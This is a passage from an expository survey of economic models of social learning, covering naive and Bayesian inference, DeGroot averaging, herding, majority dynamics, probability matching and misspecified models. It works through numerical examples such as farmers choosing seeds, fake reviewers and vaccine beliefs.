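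But sparser networks take longer to become accurate. With q = 0.1, the second to seventh people are less accurate than with q = 1, and people are more accurate only from the eighth onwards. With q = 0, everyone relies only on her own signal. A small population may therefore do better in a dense network even if its members are naive.

Dasaratha and He also study two groups whose members take turns, where each person puts weight qₛ on predecessors in their own group and q_d on those in the other. Raising either weight makes mislearning more likely, but raising q_d has a larger effect. A more segregated society is therefore less likely to mislearn if the sum of the weights stays the same. The difference can be small. With σ = 2, the probability of mislearning is 13 percent if both weights are 0.5, and 12 percent if qₛ is 0.9 and q_d is 0.1.

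Segregation helps in a naive queue because it makes early signals gain weight more slowly. When a naive queue agrees quickly, people have usually settled on a view before it reflects much independent evidence. In a large, balanced society that follows the DeGroot rule, segregation only delays agreement.

The two groups always agree eventually if choices reveal exact beliefs, because one group becomes confident enough to persuade the other. But if people see only which of two actions others chose, the groups can disagree forever. Suppose σ = 2, qₛ = 0.8 and q_d = 0.2. A naive agent then gives about twice as much weight to a choice by someone in her own group as to one by someone in the other. If she sees that ten people in her group have chosen A and ten in the other have chosen B, she puts the odds at about 37 to 1 in favor of A. Her own signal then has less than a one in a thousand chance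 of changing her mind, whichever state is true.

Her choice of A then makes the next person in her group even more confident, and the same happens with B in the other group. The chance of a defection falls so quickly that, with positive probability, nobody ever defects, even though everyone eventually sees an unlimited number of people choosing the other action. Bayesian agents in a comparable random network would almost surely come to agree.

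### False beliefs that good early evidence can't prevent

These mistakes all begin with misleading early signals, so a better start would help a naive population. If 100 people chose before seeing anyone else's choice, their signals would all get equal weight. Naive people who then chose one after another would reach a belief as accurate as one based on about 102 signals, instead of three, and would hardly ever mislearn.

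Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2015), in *Naive Social Learning, Mislearning, and Unlearning*, show that this remedy works when there are two states and everyone wants the same thing, but can fail otherwise. In their model, each large generation sees only the previous generation's actions. The first generation relies on private signals and is large enough that the second learns the truth. The third generation sees the choices of people who are nearly certain, but interprets each choice as if it were based on one weak signal. It can therefore "unlearn" what the second generation knew.

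In one example, a new seed suits either salty soil, which 70 percent of farmers have, or less salty soil, which the other 30 percent have. Half the farmers have a private signal about which soil the seed suits, and each signal has an 80 percent chance of being right. If farmers relied only on private signals, 31 percent would plant the seed if it suited salty soil, and 19 percent would if it suited less salty soil. It actually suits less salty soil, so 19 percent of farmers in the first village plant it. Farmers in the second village infer from this which soil the seed suits, and the 30 percent with that soil plant it.

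Farmers in the third village see that 30 percent of the second village planted the seed. They expected 31 percent if the seed suits the majority and 19 percent if it suits the minority, so they conclude that it suits the majority. If the second village has 100 farmers, 30 adopters would be about 32 times as likely in the first case as in the second. In the third village, the 70 percent with unsuitable soil then plant the seed, and the 30 percent who should plant it don't. The fourth village sees 70 percent, which is also closer to 31 than to 19, so it makes the same mistake, as does every later village. If the seed did suit the majority, every village from the second on would correctly believe so, which means the villages end up with the same belief whatever the truth is.

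More generally, let Tₓ(m) be the share of people who choose option m if everyone is certain of state x, and let P_y(m) be the share who would choose it in state y using only their own signals. After seeing a generation that is certain of x, naive agents come to believe in the state y that minimises

−Σ (over options m) Tₓ(m) log P_y(m).

People who treat each action as independent evidence come to believe in the state in which people with only private signals would be most likely to produce the choices they see. A belief in x can therefore last only if x is the state that best explains, in this way, the choices of people who believe x. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin call a state "abandoned" if society can never settle on it, even when it is true. In some environments no belief can last, and beliefs cycle endlessly from one generation to the next.

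Abandoned states must exist if people have the same preferences and there are more states than options. Once everyone knows which option is best, everyone chooses it, and naive observers can draw only one conclusion from each consensus. Suppose project A returns either 2 or 6 percent and project B independently returns either 0 or 4. If A returns 6 and B returns 4, the second generation learns this and everyone invests in A. The third generation thinks that so many independent investors probably wouldn't all choose A unless it were much better than B, so it concludes that B returns 0.

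In such settings, naive agents come to believe that the most popular option is as good as possible and that all others are as bad as possible. They still choose the best option if it costs the same as the others. But they may pay far too much or wait too long for it when a slightly worse alternative is available.

This exaggeration can also make people adopt something they should avoid. Suppose there are many treatments for a disease and none works well, so only desperate patients should try one. Once these patients know which treatment is least bad, they all choose it. Later observers assume that each patient chose independently, and conclude that the treatment must work because so many picked it. Even patients who would be better off with no treatment then start taking it.

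Large generations make these results easy to see, but Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin prove that people abandon the same states when they act one at a time and see the entire history. In that case, unlike with large generations, early signals help determine which of the remaining states people come to believe in.

### Why repeated averaging is more forgiving

People who follow the DeGroot rule make a similar mistake, since they keep treating their neighbours' opinions as new. Yet a large society of averagers can learn the truth, while a naive queue of any length is no more accurate than three people. In an earlier version of their paper, Dasaratha and He (2017) show that one framework covers both cases. They represent each person in each round as a separate agent. After the first round, agents have no signals of their own and listen only to agents from the round before, with weights that add up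 to one. A person's influence then approaches her influence weight under the DeGroot rule.

In both cases, accuracy depends on how evenly influence is spread. Under repeated averaging, all signals are present before anyone starts repeating them. In a balanced network, people repeat them about equally often, so a larger population reduces each person's share of the total. In the queue, the first signal has passed through 998 people by the time the thousandth person arrives. Adding more people doesn't reduce the first person's share, because each newcomer counts her own signal only once while the counts of earlier signals keep growing.

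Weights that add up to more than one don't cause this problem by themselves. In *Information diffusion in networks with the Bayesian Peer Influence heuristic*, Levy and Razin (2018) study the rule of adding log-odds in full. Suppose a thousand people repeatedly apply this rule to the beliefs of ten people each, including themselves, in a connected network where observation is mutual. After many rounds, everyone has counted every signal far too many times, but each signal almost the same number of times. They become much too confident, but on the side that the signals together favour. But if new signals keep arriving, the same rule can cause mislearning, as it did when Ruth and Sam gave each other's log-odds full weight.

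Averaging can still fail if the network is unbalanced enough. On the line where people give their left neighbor twice as much weight as their right, influence is split in the same proportions as in the naive queue, and the consensus is again only as accurate as the average of three independent signals.

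## Can people learn by copying choices or comparing payoffs?

A farmer sees which seed her neighbour planted, and perhaps how well it grew, but rarely what he believes. She can't average opinions she doesn't hear, but she can copy the more popular seed, plant whichever did better last season, or weigh popularity against performance.

### Popularity as a memory

In *Rules of Thumb for Social Learning*, Ellison and Fudenberg (1993) study people who choose between two technologies using only recent results. Some of these people also lean towards the more popular technology.

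Suppose seed A yields one bushel per acre more than seed B on average, but each season's weather changes the difference by anything from −4 to +4 bushels, with all values equally likely. The weather is the same for everyone. Each season, a fixed share of farmers reconsider their choice, and they plant A if

A's yield − B's yield last season > m × (share planting B − share planting A).

The number m is the weight on popularity. If m is zero, farmers plant last season's winner. A wins 62.5 percent of the time, so A's share keeps fluctuating around an average of 62.5 percent, and the farmers never settle on the better seed.

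| Weight on popularity, m | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 3 | Some farmers keep switching back to B |
| From 3 to just below 5 | Everyone plants A |
| 5 or more | Everyone plants the same seed, possibly B |

The rule works well when m = 4. If a share x of farmers plant A, those who reconsider choose A with probability x + 1/8, or with certainty once x is above 7/8. This is always more than x, so A's share tends to rise until everyone plants it. If B were better by one bushel, the probability would be x − 1/8 and B would take over instead. Popularity helps because it reflects the results of earlier seasons, which the farmers have forgotten. But if m is too large, a seed that few people plant can't outyield the other by enough to overcome its unpopularity.

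A better seed can spread slowly when it is new. With m = 4 and hardly anyone planting A, farmers wait eight seasons on average for a harvest good enough to persuade them. A Bayesian agent who knows that one seed yields a bushel more on average, but not which one, needs an average of only four seasons to find out. Only the better seed can beat the other by more than three bushels, so she can be certain as soon as she sees a gap that large.

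Ellison and Fudenberg also consider cases where the better technology depends on location. Suppose seed A's advantage over seed B grows by one bushel with each kilometre east and is zero at a milestone. Farmers compare the average yields of the two seeds within four kilometres of home. A farmer at the edge of the area where people plant A sees it only to her east, where it does better than on her own land. Farmers therefore end up planting A as far as two kilometres west of the milestone. If they looked only one kilometre away, the error would be half a kilometre, but a new seed would spread more slowly.

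### Why hearing from fewer people can help

People often hear about only a few others' experiences. In *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Social Learning*, Ellison and Fudenberg (1995) find that when people communicate less, they are more likely to all end up making the same choice, and that this shared choice can be the better one.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose seed A does better than seed B in 80 percent of seasons. Each season, one farmer in ten reconsiders which seed to plant and asks N others about their last harvest. If their harvests and her own include both seeds, she plants the one that did better. Otherwise, she keeps planting the same seed.

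Now suppose almost everyone plants A. After a season in which A did better, nearly all the B farmers who reconsider switch, so B's share falls by 10 percent. After a season in which B did better, A farmers switch only if they happen to hear from someone who planted B. B's share then grows by about 10N percent. On average, the logarithm of B's share changes by

0.8 × log 0.9 + 0.2 × log(1 + 0.1N)

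per season. This is negative if N is five or less, so B disappears. If N is six or more, B keeps coming back. With very large samples, everyone who reconsiders follows last season's winner, and A's share averages only 80 percent.

Farmers who ask only a few people seldom hear about a rare seed, which has the same effect as giving weight to popularity. This can lead everyone to choose the worse seed. If A beats B in only 55 percent of seasons and half the farmers reconsider each time, everyone can end up planting B when each farmer asks one person. Unlike Bayesian agents, these farmers can be worse off with more information, because they overreact to a single season.

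### Learning from neighbours' harvests

In Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal's *Learning from Neighbours* (1998), each farmer remembers every harvest she has seen, on her own land and her neighbours'. She applies Bayes' rule to these harvests and plants the seed she currently thinks best. But she draws no inference from her neighbours' choices. Suppose Sam keeps planting a seed that has failed on every plot Ruth can see. He has probably seen it succeed somewhere else, but Ruth doesn't consider this.

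In a strongly connected society, everyone's choices still end up earning the same expected payoff. If Sam keeps planting the same type of seed forever, Ruth sees unlimited harvests from it and learns exactly how good it is. She can't keep planting something she thinks is worse, so in the long run she does at least as well as Sam. The person who observes Ruth does at least as well as Ruth, and so on along a chain of observation that eventually returns to Sam, so they must all do equally well. Unless two types of seed are equally good, everyone ends up planting the same one.

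Farmers may all plant the worse seed, because they can't learn about a seed that none of them plants. Bala and Goyal's main example is a "royal family", a small group that everyone observes. Suppose farmers know that the old seed succeeds half the time, while a new one succeeds with probability 2/3 if it is good and 1/3 if it is bad. Everyone initially puts the odds that the new seed is good at 3 to 2, so everyone tries it. Each farmer sees her own harvest, those of two neighbours and those of four royals.

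The new seed is in fact good, but all four royals' crops fail, which happens one time in 81. Each failure halves the odds and each success doubles them. Even a farmer who sees three successes around her ends up with odds of

3/2 × 2³ × (1/2)⁴ = 3/4,

so she returns to the old seed, as does everyone else. The society could have a billion members, with the new seed succeeding on two thirds of their plots, and they would still all abandon it after one season.

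Without the royals, this is very unlikely in a large society. Each farmer has some fixed chance of seeing harvests good enough that she never gives up the new seed. These chances are nearly independent for farmers who live far apart, so in a large enough population at least one almost certainly keeps planting it, and her neighbours eventually learn from her. The royals do harm because their bad luck affects everyone at once, as a prominent group's does under averaging.

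Drawing inferences from others' choices wouldn't help the farmers in this example. Every farmer switches regardless of what she has seen locally, so a Bayesian agent learns nothing from watching others switch. If she cared only about the next harvest, she would switch too. To learn more, the farmers would have to share their results more widely or be willing to lose some income on an experiment.

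### Following the majority

People often see others' choices but not the results. Under majority dynamics, each person starts with the choice her own signal favours and then, in each round, adopts whatever most of her neighbours chose in the round before. To avoid ties, people with an even number of neighbours also count themselves. In a finite network where observation is mutual, each person's choice eventually either stops changing or alternates between the two options forever.

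Mossel, Neeman and Tamuz (2012), in *Majority Dynamics and Aggregation of Information in Social Networks*, ask when a vote held after many rounds still picks the right option. Consider a large ring where each person counts herself and her two neighbours. Any two neighbours who agree will keep their choice forever, since each already has a majority of two out of three. If each signal is right with probability p, the share of people who end up right is

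(2p² − p³) / (1 − p + p²).

For p = 2/3 this is 16/21, or 76 percent. The final majority is almost certainly right, but nearly a quarter of the population stays wrong. Bayesian agents who repeatedly saw each other's choices would almost certainly all end up right if the ring were large enough. So would people who averaged their probabilities, because they would all end up assigning a probability close to 5/9 to the true state.

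More generally, Mossel and colleagues group people into social types. Two people have the same type if nobody could tell them apart on a nameless map of the network. Everyone on a ring has the same type, while the person at the hub of a star has her own type. The probability that the final majority is right tends to one as the number of people in the smallest type grows, no matter how many rounds people talk.

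The proof treats the whole process, from the first choices to the final vote, as a single voting rule. This rule treats both options alike, so each would win half the time if the signals were worthless, and an extra first choice for A never makes A lose. A person is pivotal if changing her first choice alone would change the result. As p rises above one half, the probability of a correct result rises at a rate equal to the sum of everyone's chances of being pivotal. Suppose every type is large. If one person is often pivotal, so are the many others of her type, and the sum is large. If nobody is often pivotal, a theorem about voting rules shows that the sum is still large as long as the result is uncertain. Either way, the probability rises so quickly that even a slight advantage in the signals makes the right result nearly certain.

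This argument also covers people who give some friends more weight than others, or who change their minds only when all their friends disagree. It doesn't cover Bayesian agents, because they sometimes anti-imitate, which means that seeing a friend choose an action makes them less likely to choose it.

A small type can lead most of the population to the wrong option. In an example from Mossel and colleagues, each person's first choice is right with probability p = 2/3. Three leaders see everyone, and everyone sees them. The rest live in households of four and see only the leaders and their own household, including themselves. All three leaders start out wrong one time in 27. When that happens, everyone in a household with at least one wrong member sees at least four wrong choices out of seven, so 80 percent of households adopt the wrong option. In the same round, the leaders see the population's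 first choices, which are mostly right, and correct themselves. However, the four members of each wrong household now outvote the three leaders, so these households stay wrong. A round later, the leaders see a wrong majority and join it.

Eli Berger constructed arbitrarily large networks in which 18 people can convert everyone else if they start out agreeing. With p = 2/3, the chance that all 18 start out wrong is about one in 387 million, but it doesn't shrink as the population grows.

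Berger's networks need people with more and more neighbours. Tamuz and Tessler (2013), in *Majority Dynamics and the Retention of Information*, conjecture that if the number of neighbours is limited, the final choices in a large population always contain enough information to work out the true state. They prove this for networks where the number of people within a given distance doesn't grow too quickly, if the signals are accurate enough. In such networks, a person never changes her mind once everyone within a certain distance agrees with her, so local agreement preserves some of the original evidence. The final majority could still be wrong, so it may take an outside observer to work out the true state from the choices.

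For everyone to end up right, the network must also have no small groups whose members mostly see each other, because such a group can hold a wrong opinion forever. Mossel and colleagues prove that majority dynamics lead everyone to the truth in large, well-mixed networks where all people have the same number of neighbours, if the signals are accurate enough. The required accuracy falls as the number of neighbours rises.

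### Matching probabilities

When people choose one after another, copying the majority can start a herd. Arieli, Babichenko and Mueller-Frank (2021), in *Sequential Naive Learning*, find a simple rule that avoids this. Each person sees how many of her predecessors chose A and how many chose B, and takes A's share as her prior probability for A. She updates this prior on her own signal by Bayes' rule, then chooses A with a probability equal to her updated belief in A, which psychologists call probability matching. For example, if she is 75 percent sure of A, she chooses B 25 percent of the time rather than always choosing A.

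If A has a 75 percent chance of being correct, someone who matches that probability by choosing A 75 percent of the time is right only 62.5 percent of the time, while someone who always chooses A is right 75 percent of the time. But matching leads to the truth for every informative signal structure, as long as no signal rules out a state completely, and no other decision rule combined with this prior does so. The process starts with one choice of each kind so that nobody begins with a prior of 0 or 1.

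With signals that are right two times in three, the two decision rules compare as follows:

| Earlier choices for A | Decision rule | Chooses A after a signal for A | Chooses A after a signal for B | Chance of A if A is true | Chance of A if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Matching | 75% | 43% | 64% | 54% |
| 60% | Likelier option | 100% | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | Matching | 95% | 82% | 90.4% | 86.1% |
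| 90% | Likelier option | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 60 percent, people who choose the likelier option follow their own signals, which reveals more than matching does. At 90 percent, they ignore their signals and choose A whether or not it is true. If the first two people both get a wrong signal, which happens one time in nine, everyone after them makes the wrong choice. With matching, each signal has some effect on the choice. This makes the person choosing less likely to be right, but everyone after her benefits from the information.

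The proof compares the sequence of choices to adding balls to an urn. If the share of blue balls is x, the next ball is blue with probability f(x). When f(x) is above x for every x between 0 and 1, the share of blue balls tends to one. Under matching, a person's average chance of choosing A, before anyone knows the state, equals her prior x. Signals raise this chance above x if A is true and lower it below x if B is true, so the share of correct choices tends to one.

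Under any decision rule other than matching, there is some belief at which people choose A too often or too rarely. Suppose they choose A 70 percent of the time when they are 60 percent sure of it. If signals are very weak, beliefs stay close to the prior, so A's share can keep rising from 60 percent even if B is true. Matching therefore has to be exact to work for every signal structure, but Arieli and colleagues think approximate matching is enough for any particular structure.

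People who match probabilities don't need to know how accurate other people's signals are. Matching still works if accuracy varies, as long as signals don't gradually become uninformative along the sequence. People who match also learn the truth when signals are bounded, unlike Bayesian agents in the same sequence.

People learn extremely slowly by matching, however. The first person to use it has an even prior and is right only 5/9 of the time, although her signal is right 2/3 of the time. When a small share y of choices are wrong, the next choice is wrong with a probability of about y − y²/2, which is barely lower than y. If the share moved by its expected amount at every step, about 16 percent of choices would still be wrong after a million people, and 8 percent after a trillion. A matching queue would need well over a hundred people to overtake a Bayesian queue in accuracy.

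The choice of prior matters as much as the decision rule. Arieli and colleagues prove that if people instead form their prior by Eyster and Rabin's naive inference, no decision rule leads to the truth, whatever the signal structure, as long as no signal rules out a state. This is because the prior then depends on the difference between the number of people who chose each option, not on the share who did. If 1,020 people have chosen A and 1,000 have chosen B, A's share is 50.5 percent, but a naive agent who treats each choice as 2-to-1 evidence for the chosen option puts the odds for A at about a million to one.

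### How much can a choice between two actions convey?

Mueller-Frank and Neri ask whether any simple rule could do better when people in a network repeatedly see their neighbours' choices. They consider all rules under which a person responds only to the previous round, does so in the same way every round, and needs to know nothing about the network beyond her neighbours. They call naive inference from actions quasi-Bayesian updating, which means following the majority when there are two equally likely states and the signals for each are equally strong.

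Their standard requires everyone to end up with the action that the first choices together justify, in every connected network and for every possible set of first choices. They prove this is possible only if a single first choice of one particular action outweighs any number of choices of the other.

For example, suppose each person tests a well, and a test shows contamination 10 percent of the time if the well is contaminated and 1 percent of the time if it is clean. A positive test multiplies the odds of contamination by 10, and a negative test divides them by only 1.1, so one positive test outweighs 24 negative ones. (Mueller-Frank and Neri give 30, but 1.1²⁵ is already above 10.) In a group of up to 25 people, everyone should avoid the well if anyone's test is positive. Quasi-Bayesian agents do this. Anyone who sees a neighbour avoiding the well avoids it too, so the warning spreads along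 the shortest paths.

A star network shows why other cases fail. Each person at the edge sees only herself and the hub, so her rule needs a default action for when the two disagree. If the default is A, anyone at the edge who starts with A keeps it forever. If even one person at the edge starts with A, the group can therefore agree on the right action only if that action is A.

Among rules that treat all neighbours alike, only quasi-Bayesian updating can meet the standard. In most other settings, including the symmetric one with two states, it fails in any network where two people are more than four steps apart. Suppose just enough people start with the right action for the initial choices to justify it, and one of them is far from the others. She sees nobody who agrees with her, so she switches, without having persuaded anyone. Nobody remembers the first round, and the choices in the next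 round favour the wrong action.

This failure happens only with particular first choices, which may be rare, so it doesn't contradict Mossel and colleagues' finding that the majority on a large ring is almost certainly right.

Knowing the whole network doesn't help by itself. In a star, the hub sees everyone's first choices and can pick the right action in the second round. But if the people at the edge always copy her previous choice, they spend the second round copying her first one. If that choice was wrong, she sees a wrong majority in the third round and doesn't remember the earlier one. The problem disappears if rules can change over time, because the people at the edge can then wait one round before copying her.

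With such rules, a small group can preserve all the relevant information. Mueller-Frank and Neri show that in a network of a billion people, 31 who all see each other are enough. The others pass their first choices along one at a time, and the 31 use their own choices as binary digits to count how many people started with each action. When the count is complete, the 31 choose the right action and everyone else copies it. People must know in which round to pass on whose choice, and they may have to ignore their own payoffs for a very long time.

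## How accurate must people's understanding of one another be?

A naive agent ignores that others learn from each other, while a Bayesian agent knows exactly how they do it. Most people are probably somewhere in between. They may know their friends' friends but nobody further away, or understand everything about online reviews except how many are fake. Economists describe such people with misspecified models, in which each person applies Bayes' rule with a mistaken belief about how others choose or what they know. Nearly correct models sometimes produce nearly correct beliefs, but in some settings even a tiny error can make a whole population certain of something false.

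### Knowing only one's own neighbours

Li and Tan (2016), in *Learning in Local Networks*, study people who know their neighbours and the links among them, and who behave as if nobody else existed. In each round, each person reports her beliefs to her neighbours. She also works out what each neighbour should believe, given what she thinks he has heard. If his report differs from this, she treats the difference as new evidence.

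This prevents the most obvious repetition. If Ruth tells Sam about a signal, she expects his next report to include it, so she learns nothing when it does. If Ruth, Sam and Tess all know each other, Sam and Tess hear Ruth's news at the same time, and each knows that the other heard it.

Li and Tan prove that everyone reaches the correct Bayesian belief if the network is a "social quilt", meaning that it consists of groups whose members all know each other, and the groups are joined like the branches of a tree. In such a network, news never returns to someone who has already heard it.

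Problems start when news can travel around a loop that nobody sees in full. Suppose Ruth, Sam, Tess and Uma form a ring in that order, and each knows only the two people next to her. Only Ruth receives a signal. The table shows how many times each person counts it:

| Round | Ruth | Sam | Tess | Uma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
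| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Tess hears the news from Sam and Uma, who have no other contacts as far as she knows, so she counts two signals. Sam recognises one of these as the one he passed on, but he thinks the other is new. From then on, everyone adds two copies of the signal every four rounds. If the signal was 2-to-1 evidence, Ruth's odds after 20 rounds are 2,048 to 1.

If all four people receive signals, each signal goes round the ring equally often. People then become far too confident, but they believe in the state that the signals together favour. With several loops, the number of copies of each signal grows exponentially, and Li and Tan find that some people's beliefs may never settle.

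An extra link can make matters worse. Suppose Sam and Uma also know each other. When Ruth tells them her news, each knows that the other has heard it. But Tess, who doesn't know about Ruth, thinks Sam and Uma have each received a signal of their own. She expects both to become more confident once they hear each other. When they don't, she concludes that each has just received a signal pointing the other way, and her beliefs swing back and forth forever.

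Li and Tan's agents learn correctly in any network if every signal rules out some states with certainty, because ruling out a state twice has the same effect as ruling it out once. They also learn correctly if everyone knows the whole network.

### A small error about other people's tastes

In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) consider people who understand each other much better. The state, such as the quality of a product, can be any number in an interval. Each member of a very large population gets one private signal at the start. In every period, she chooses between two actions, such as recommending the product or not, and then sees the choice of one random person. Choices depend on tastes as well as beliefs, and people never observe their payoffs. If they know how tastes are distributed, they all learn the true quality.

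Now suppose people are slightly wrong about tastes. Quality ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and people think that if everyone believed the quality was b, a share b of the population would recommend the product. But unknown to everyone else, 1 percent of the population are fake reviewers who always recommend it, so the actual share is 0.99b + 0.01.

Frick and colleagues show that long-run beliefs behave as in a simpler process, where everyone sees the whole population's choices each round and adopts the quality that best explains them. If the true quality is 0.3 and people start out believing this, the simpler process gives:

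| Round | Believed quality | Share expected to recommend | Share who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 30.0% | 30.7% |
| 1 | 0.307 | 30.7% | 31.4% |
| 50 | 0.576 | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| 100 | 0.744 | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| 125 | 0.800 | 80.0% | 80.2% |

The first discrepancy is tiny, and people explain it by concluding that quality is slightly higher than they thought. But this belief leads more of them to recommend the product, which creates another discrepancy. They end up believing that quality is as high as possible, whatever the true quality is.

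If people instead read reviews by buyers who had all judged the product for themselves, the same share of fakes would raise their estimate from 0.3 to 0.307 and no further. Those reviews depend directly on quality. In Frick and colleagues' model, choices increasingly depend on quality only through what people already believe, because each person has one private signal and gives it less weight as she sees more choices.

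Let S(b) be the share who actually recommend the product when everyone believes b, and Ŝ(b) the share people expect. Except at the ends of the range, a belief can last only if

S(b) = Ŝ(b).

The true state doesn't appear in this equation. If people are right about tastes, every b satisfies it, and the original signals determine which b they settle on. If they are slightly wrong, there may be only one solution, or none. Frick and colleagues prove that for any state, there is an arbitrarily small error about tastes that makes everyone certain of that state, whatever the true state is.

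People who underestimate how much tastes vary end up with a moderate belief. For example, if half a percent of the population always recommend the product and another half a percent never do, S(b) is 0.99b + 0.005, and everyone becomes certain that quality is 0.5. Half the population then recommend the product, as people expect, so they see no sign of their mistake. If people instead overestimate how much tastes vary, the simpler process leads to one extreme or the other from almost every starting point. More generally, for well-behaved distributions of tastes, any error leaves only finitely many possible long-run beliefs.

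### What keeps small errors small

Fresh information about the state limits the damage. Suppose a share φ of the population ignore others and always judge the product for themselves, so that a share q of them recommend it when its quality is q. If 1 percent of the rest are fake reviewers, the belief settles where

b = φq + (1 − φ)(0.99b + 0.01).

If the true quality is 0.3, people end up believing it is 0.36 when φ is 10 percent, but 0.65 when φ is 1 percent. For any fixed φ above zero, the error vanishes as the share of fakes shrinks to zero. But a small mistake can still have a large effect if independent judgement is equally rare. Frick and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for people who keep receiving private signals.

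Having fewer possible states also helps. If quality could only be 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8, people who believed it was 0.3 would see 30.7 percent recommend the product. That is much closer to 30 than to 40, so they would keep their belief. If quality could take any value in steps of 0.001, their belief would still climb to 0.8. Frick and colleagues prove that for any finite set of states, people learn the truth if their error is small enough, but the permitted error shrinks to zero as the set becomes richer. They suggest that a central bank might therefore do better to publish vague rather than precise news.

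A few well-informed people can keep everyone else's beliefs close to the truth. If they know the true distribution of tastes and exactly how many others are wrong about it, they learn the true state, and their choices keep providing information about that state. The others then get close to the truth too, if their own error about tastes is small enough. But if the well-informed group is even slightly wrong about how many people are mistaken, the others' error about tastes, however small, can again make both groups certain of the same false state.

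### Correct learning, mislearning, cycling and disagreement

Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, study people who choose one after another and see all earlier choices. There are two possible states, A and B. Some people always follow their own signals, and everyone who learns from others knows that such people exist, so choices always carry information. People may disagree about how strong a piece of evidence is, but not about which of two pieces favours A more. Under these assumptions, Bohren and Hauser prove that everyone learns the truth if their models are close enough to correct.

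Their general criterion covers larger errors too, and requires checking only what happens when people are almost certain. Let P(a) be the actual probability that the next person chooses a, and P̂(a | A) and P̂(a | B) the probabilities that observers assign to this choice in each state. On average, the next choice changes the observers' log-odds for A by

D = Σ (over choices a) P(a) log [P̂(a | A) / P̂(a | B)].

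If A is true and all observers share one model, the sign of D determines the outcome:

| D when almost certain of A | D when almost certain of B | Long-run beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Certain of A |
| Positive | Negative | Certain of A or of B, depending on chance |
| Negative | Positive | Never settle |
| Negative | Negative | Certain of B |

Aislinn Bohren's 2016 model, a special case of this framework, describes people who misjudge how many others follow their own signals. Suppose 30 percent of people do, signals are right two times in three, and everyone else follows the herd once they are almost certain. By the criterion above, observers are sure to learn the truth if they estimate the share who follow their own signals at between about 21 and 41 percent.

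If people overestimate the share of others who are independent, they give too much weight to those who are only following the herd, and may become certain of either state. If they underestimate it, their beliefs never settle. Suppose they are almost certain of A and think that only 15 percent of people are independent. They expect 5 percent of choices to be B, but 10 percent are. Each of these choices is 2-to-1 evidence for B, while they think most of the many choices of A are copied. Their confidence in A therefore falls. If they become almost certain of B, their confidence in B falls in the same way.

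When people have different models, the criterion has to be checked for every combination of certainties, including those where some people are certain of A and others of B. Bohren and Hauser show that such disagreement can last even though everyone sees the same history. For example, suppose A is true and almost everyone follows her own signal, so that two thirds choose A. An unbiased observer becomes certain of A. A partisan observer treats each choice of B as 3-to-1 evidence for B, but each choice of A as only 1.15-to-1 evidence for A. She becomes certain of B, because

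(1/3) log 3 > (2/3) log 1.15.

Some mistakes even help. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) shows that when people slightly underrate the quality of others' signals, and so give too little weight to earlier choices, the expected total number of wrong choices can be finite even with signals for which it would be infinite among correct Bayesian agents. This is presumably because people break wrong herds sooner.

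### Choices that go missing

Websites are often more likely to show some choices than others. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (Zhao 2026) models this by letting the chance of seeing an earlier person's choice depend on what she chose. Bayesian agents can correct for this if they know the probabilities. For example, if a site shows 90 percent of purchases and 10 percent of refusals, a visitor who sees 900 purchases and 100 refusals can infer that there were about 1,000 of each.

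A tiny error about these probabilities can prevent learning. Suppose the product is good and visitors know who came before them. They think the site shows every purchase and no refusals, but it fails to show 1 percent of purchases. When the previous visitor's purchase is missing, the next visitor concludes that he refused. She believes he knew everything she knows except her own signal, so she takes his refusal to mean that the product is at best as likely to be good as bad. If her signal is unfavourable, she refuses too.

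If 16 percent of signals are unfavourable when the product is good, every visitor after the first has at least a 0.16 percent chance of wrongly refusing it, however long the queue. With unbounded signals, the chance of a mistake would tend to zero if visitors knew the true display probabilities.

This is a much milder failure than the one Frick and colleagues describe. Zhao proves that mistakes never stop, but not that people become certain of a false state, and the guaranteed error rate shrinks as the misperception does. The example also requires visitors to think that a missing purchase is impossible, not just rare.

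### Adopting other people's interpretations

People also tell each other what a piece of evidence means. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) studies people who share both their beliefs and their expectations about what they would see if a hypothesis were true. Each person combines their neighbours' beliefs by log-linear updating and their neighbours' expectations in a similar way, possibly through a different network, then applies Bayes' rule to a new private signal. They are not fully Bayesian, because they don't correct for repetition in what they hear.

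Suppose two communities want to know whether a vaccine works. In both, 70 percent of people are vaccinated, and 40 percent of severe cases are among the vaccinated. The vaccine therefore works, preventing about 71 percent of severe disease. But the communities have different expectations:

| | Severe cases among the vaccinated if it works | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First community | 30% | 70% |
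| Second community | 5% | 80% |

The first community would reach the right conclusion on its own. The second expects near-perfect protection, so it treats each vaccinated case as 16-to-1 evidence against the vaccine and each unvaccinated case as less than 5-to-1 evidence for it. It would wrongly conclude that the vaccine doesn't work.

If the communities share only beliefs and the first has 90 percent of the influence, both learn that the vaccine works. If they also share expectations, and the second has 90 percent of the influence over expectations, both become certain that it doesn't work. If the influence is reversed in both networks, sharing expectations corrects a mistake both communities would otherwise make.

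Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides also find that sharing expectations can't help if each person's expectations under the true hypothesis already match her own data. Sharing can do harm if different communities see different data, because a single shared expectation can't fit every community's data.

In this model, new evidence arrives every period but doesn't correct the error, because people misread the evidence. They never revise their expectations when the data contradict them, which Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides call the main limitation of their model. The second community's initial error is also large, so the example doesn't show that a tiny misinterpretation would have the same effect.

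### Are these agents worse off than averagers?

Li and Tan's setting allows the fairest comparison with DeGroot averaging, because both kinds of agents can hear the same reports in the same network. On a social quilt, Li and Tan's agents pool their signals correctly, while DeGroot agents usually give some signals too much weight. In a network with many loops, Li and Tan's agents may never settle on a belief, but DeGroot agents who give their own beliefs some weight always do, and in a large balanced society they settle close to the truth.

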